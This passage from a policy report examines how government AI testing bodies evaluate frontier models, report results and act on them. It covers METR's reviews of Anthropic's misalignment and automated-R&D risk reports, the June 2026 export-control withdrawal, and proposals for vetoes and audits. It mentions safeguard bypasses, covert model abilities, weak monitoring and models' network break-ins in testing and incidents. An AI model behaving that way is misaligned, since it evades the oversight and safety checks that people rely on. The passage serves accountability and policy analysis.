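The argument for the UN is that its membership is much wider. The network has ten members, and Kenya is the only one in Africa. Most countries that will use frontier models have no institute and no say in how the models are tested. On the other hand, no government would show a secret weapons test to 193 states, and bodies of that size agree slowly. The UN could more easily agree on terms and report formats, which would help readers tell whether a Chinese and a British report of "loss of control" describe similar events. But shared terms would do little to align the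 two countries' verdicts on a model while their protocols differed.

A stronger institution is the subject of Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, who proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would promote research and share the benefits of AI, and it would also set safeguards and monitor whether countries comply. Belfield expected it to grow out of the institutes' network in five phases:

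1. The institutes run their first evaluations of frontier models.
2. They develop the network.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at the international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

The network's published work so far belongs to the first two phases. Belfield thought the whole process could take years or decades.

Countries would have a reason to join because, under a companion agreement, only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield argues that this is more practical than it sounds because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

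The plan depends on the United States, which controls much of the chip trade. In September 2026, the US asked its developers to keep new models from its closest testing partner. China has less reason to join each year because it is developing its own chips. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would also weaken if developers found ways to build frontier models with much less computation.

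The comparison with nuclear inspection is also weaker for testing than for monitoring. Two inspectors who weigh the same uranium will get nearly the same answer, but the three institutes in the 2024 exercise got three different scores from one model on the same public questions. An agency could count chips and inspect data centres with much less dispute. If it also had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, it would first need an agreed protocol, and any government that disliked the decision could challenge the number of attempts used in the tests.

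## Reporting results and deciding what follows

After testing, the testing body must report the results, and someone must decide what to do about them. In 2026 those decisions did not always match the results. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models but published no test results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra shortly after it broke into AISI's hardest simulated network.

### What a useful report states

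A good report gives a sceptical reader enough detail to work out how the testers might be wrong. Suppose a testing body has measured how often a model breaks into a simulated company network, and the grading standard rates a model "high" if it succeeds at least half the time. The table compares two ways of reporting this test.

| Item | Vague report | Useful report |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer's latest model | The version of 2 March; the developer trained it for two more weeks before release |
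| Access | Pre-release access | Nine working days, hacking filters off, no information about training data |
| Elicitation | Extensive testing | 20 runs of up to 12 hours and $500 each; prompts refined on other tasks |
| Result | The model often failed | 9 of 20 runs succeeded (45 per cent; plausible range 26 to 66) |
| Not tested | (nothing) | Runs over 12 hours; networks with a security team on duty |
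| Risk level | No cause for alarm | Undecided, because the range includes the 50 per cent threshold |

Most of the vague report is true, but a minister who read it would probably conclude that the model was safe. After reading the useful report, the same minister would ask for more test runs on the final version.

Testers can easily leave what they didn't test out of a report, because they have no result to write up. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. If the February report had listed the traffic on which the company had checked its filters, readers could at least have asked about the rest.

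Reports on agents should also describe what went wrong in successful runs. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a huge mistake it made in the process.

### What has to stay secret

A public report has to leave out unrepaired weaknesses, secret test questions, the correct answers to a weapons test and developers' trade secrets. The testing body can publish some of this later, such as a weakness the developer has since repaired, but never the steps for making a nerve agent. Attaching a date or a condition to each withheld item would help keep temporary secrecy from becoming permanent through neglect.

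An evaluator can tell readers how much its conclusions depend on evidence they can't see. METR, a non-profit, does this at the top of its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated there that no redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

The statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much less comforting. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they have to take METR's word for a lot.

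A national body could offer a further check on its reports, because legislatures have auditors with security clearance. The body could give the auditor the full text on the day it finishes a report, and the auditor would publish a sentence on whether the public version gives a fair impression. Officials would also find it harder to soften the findings later, because the auditor would have the original.

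### Publication at AISI and CAISSI

AISI publishes some results after a model's release, and it included its own mistakes in its accounts of GPT-6.2 Astra and of its accident in July. But it chooses which results to publish, and ministers won't discuss models under test, so outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished results are worse than the published ones or just less interesting.

In June 2026, officials told CAISSI to stop publishing assessments. According to the Associated Press (AP), Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the halt. CAISSI had not resumed publishing assessments by 8 November, though its partner Scale AI published DualChem in October.

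Security is a plausible reason for publishing late and leaving out details, as AISI does. It doesn't justify a complete halt to publication, which also covers models that anyone can already use. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that these decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

A reasonable minimum would be for the testing body to publish a short notice of every test once the model is on sale, giving the model's name, the test dates and whether a full report exists. This would reveal almost nothing to an attacker, and a gap in the list would immediately show that the body had stopped testing or publishing.

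### Checking a developer's claim: METR and Anthropic

Outside evaluators can also check the argument a developer makes from its own tests. Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report on its models. In the 186-page August 2026 edition, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other forms of misalignment.

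METR published its assessment of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so their agreement about July's models is little evidence that the risk from later ones will be low.

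The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes a finding of low risk much less reassuring. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This didn't reverse their verdict, but it removed one reason an outside reader might have had for accepting it.

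Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions, so readers can be fairly confident in this review. They can't be as confident in outside reviews in general, because they never see the ones that companies veto.

METR had previously accepted a conclusion while rejecting the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including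 its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields.

In November METR examined the same subject again, this time with about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff interviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

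Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the public wording was accurate but sounded more certain than the private version.

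Anthropic redacted more when reviewers saw more of its evidence. It removed nothing from an October review based on one document, but in November it removed most of the best evidence from an assessment of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a government tester who is bound to secrecy. Nobody has reported that such a tester read the full 100 pages.

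Anthropic has since given METR better terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. Anthropic can still end the arrangement. METR takes no payment from developers, but it uses their free access and computing credits.

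### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an "is-informed letter" telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

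The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

No published evidence shows that the order was based on a test result. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government had not disclosed the letter, and that Anthropic described the concern as reported ways to get around its models' safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The department therefore did not have to ask the national security agencies, or the testers who work with them, for a joint opinion. The American testing body may have examined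 the reported weakness informally, but it stopped publishing that same month, so outsiders would not know.

A report that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards is a weak reason to withdraw the model. AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, so a government that applied this standard would have to withdraw all of them. Officials need to know how long the method takes, whether it works reliably, and what dangerous help it provides that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. A testing body could answer the first two questions within days.

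The reason for lifting the order is no clearer. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Testers could have tested the old and new safeguards with the same methods and published both success rates. Instead, customers lost the models for 19 days without learning exactly what was wrong or whether anyone had fixed it.

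### Who decides after a bad result

The developer usually decides what follows a test result. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in its own policy, applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and released the model. Anthropic's policy gives its senior officers, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company a chance to stop a big advance in capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company.

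A minister can act faster than anyone else outside the company and, as in June, with less explanation. The company can negotiate or go to court afterwards, but its model is unavailable in the meantime.

A regulator has to build a case before it acts. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may talk to the developer before the Commission makes a request, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine, which it can challenge in the EU's courts.

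Anthropic's leaked bill would let the government block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in October. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, complained that this was an "enormously high bar", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the draft better, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei also pointed out that he had publicly called in June for the government to have the power to block releases.

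The European and American legal standards could lead to opposite decisions. Suppose testers find that a model raises beginners' success rate in a practice task for growing pathogens from 20 to 45 per cent. The Commission could reasonably call this a serious and substantiated concern. An American judge applying Anthropic's draft would ask what makes the catastrophe imminent, and the government could not name an attacker or a date, or show that anyone had tried. Test results rarely show imminence, because they measure what a model could help somebody do. A judge could use them much more easily if the law referred to a substantial probability of mass casualties.

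The bill's supporters can point to June, when a court hearing would have forced the government to produce its evidence. Lowering the standard of proof but keeping the hearing would preserve that benefit.

### Whether testers should have a veto

AISI takes no responsibility for release decisions, and there are good reasons to keep it that way. A veto, like a power to impose fines, would make developers less candid with testers. Release decisions also depend on things that tests don't measure, such as how many hospitals could use a new model to repair their software before attackers find the flaws. And a body with a veto would face lobbying over borderline scores.

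A testing body's errors would also be more serious if it could veto releases. Suppose it tests 40 models a year, two of which are too dangerous to release. Its tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe ones. On average it would flag 1.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year. If it vetoed every model it flagged, about half of its vetoes would be mistakes, even though the tests are quite accurate.

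The argument for a veto is that developers and ministers can ignore a warning. A developer may have already announced its release date, and a minister may not understand the report or may not read it until the model is public. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays when the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluations and hiring outsiders. If nobody has to respond to government testers, that role could be very small.

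The US National Transportation Safety Board is an example of a compromise. It investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but can't order an airline or a regulator to do anything. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department. The deadline would have to be days for an AI model about to be released. A testing body could also have the power to delay a release for two weeks when a result crosses a published threshold, and use the time to repeat the test by another method. The delay would end automatically unless a minister or a court extended it for stated reasons.

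If the flaws in the two methods were unrelated, the repeat test would cut the number of wrongly flagged models from 1.9 a year to about 0.1. But the two tests together would catch only 81 per cent of dangerous models, so the decider should see both results, not just the second. Most of the burden would fall on honest developers, who between them would lose two weeks about twice a year. That seems acceptable, and it is less than Anthropic lost in June.

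### Measuring whether a testing body works

The simplest measure of a testing body is the number of faults it finds that developers then fix. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But the total can mislead, because it rises when models get worse as well as when testers get better. A body should also report how many faults developers fixed before release, how many they fixed afterwards, how many are still open and how long the fixes took.

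A testing body can estimate how many faults it missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 12 ways round a model's safeguards and the other finds 10, including 6 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total near 20. Together the teams found 16, so they missed about 4. The number missed is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

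Changed decisions matter more than faults but are harder to count, since a developer can say it would have made the change anyway. A testing body could ask the developer to write down its planned release date, safeguards and customers before the tests start, then compare the plan with what the developer does. With GPT-5, the release went ahead but the safeguards changed, which should count as a changed decision.

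Preparing for an outside inspection can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth break-in by its models while gathering transcripts to send to METR. METR deserves some credit for the discovery, although it had not yet read the transcripts.

Two other figures would show where a body is failing. One is the share of new frontier models it tested before release, with the number of days it had for each. The other is the number of dangerous abilities it missed. Whenever a model turns out after release to have a dangerous ability, the body should check its own report and publish whether it had found the ability, looked for it and missed it, or never looked. Outsiders can't calculate any of these figures for CAISSI since June, because they don't have a list of the models it has tested.
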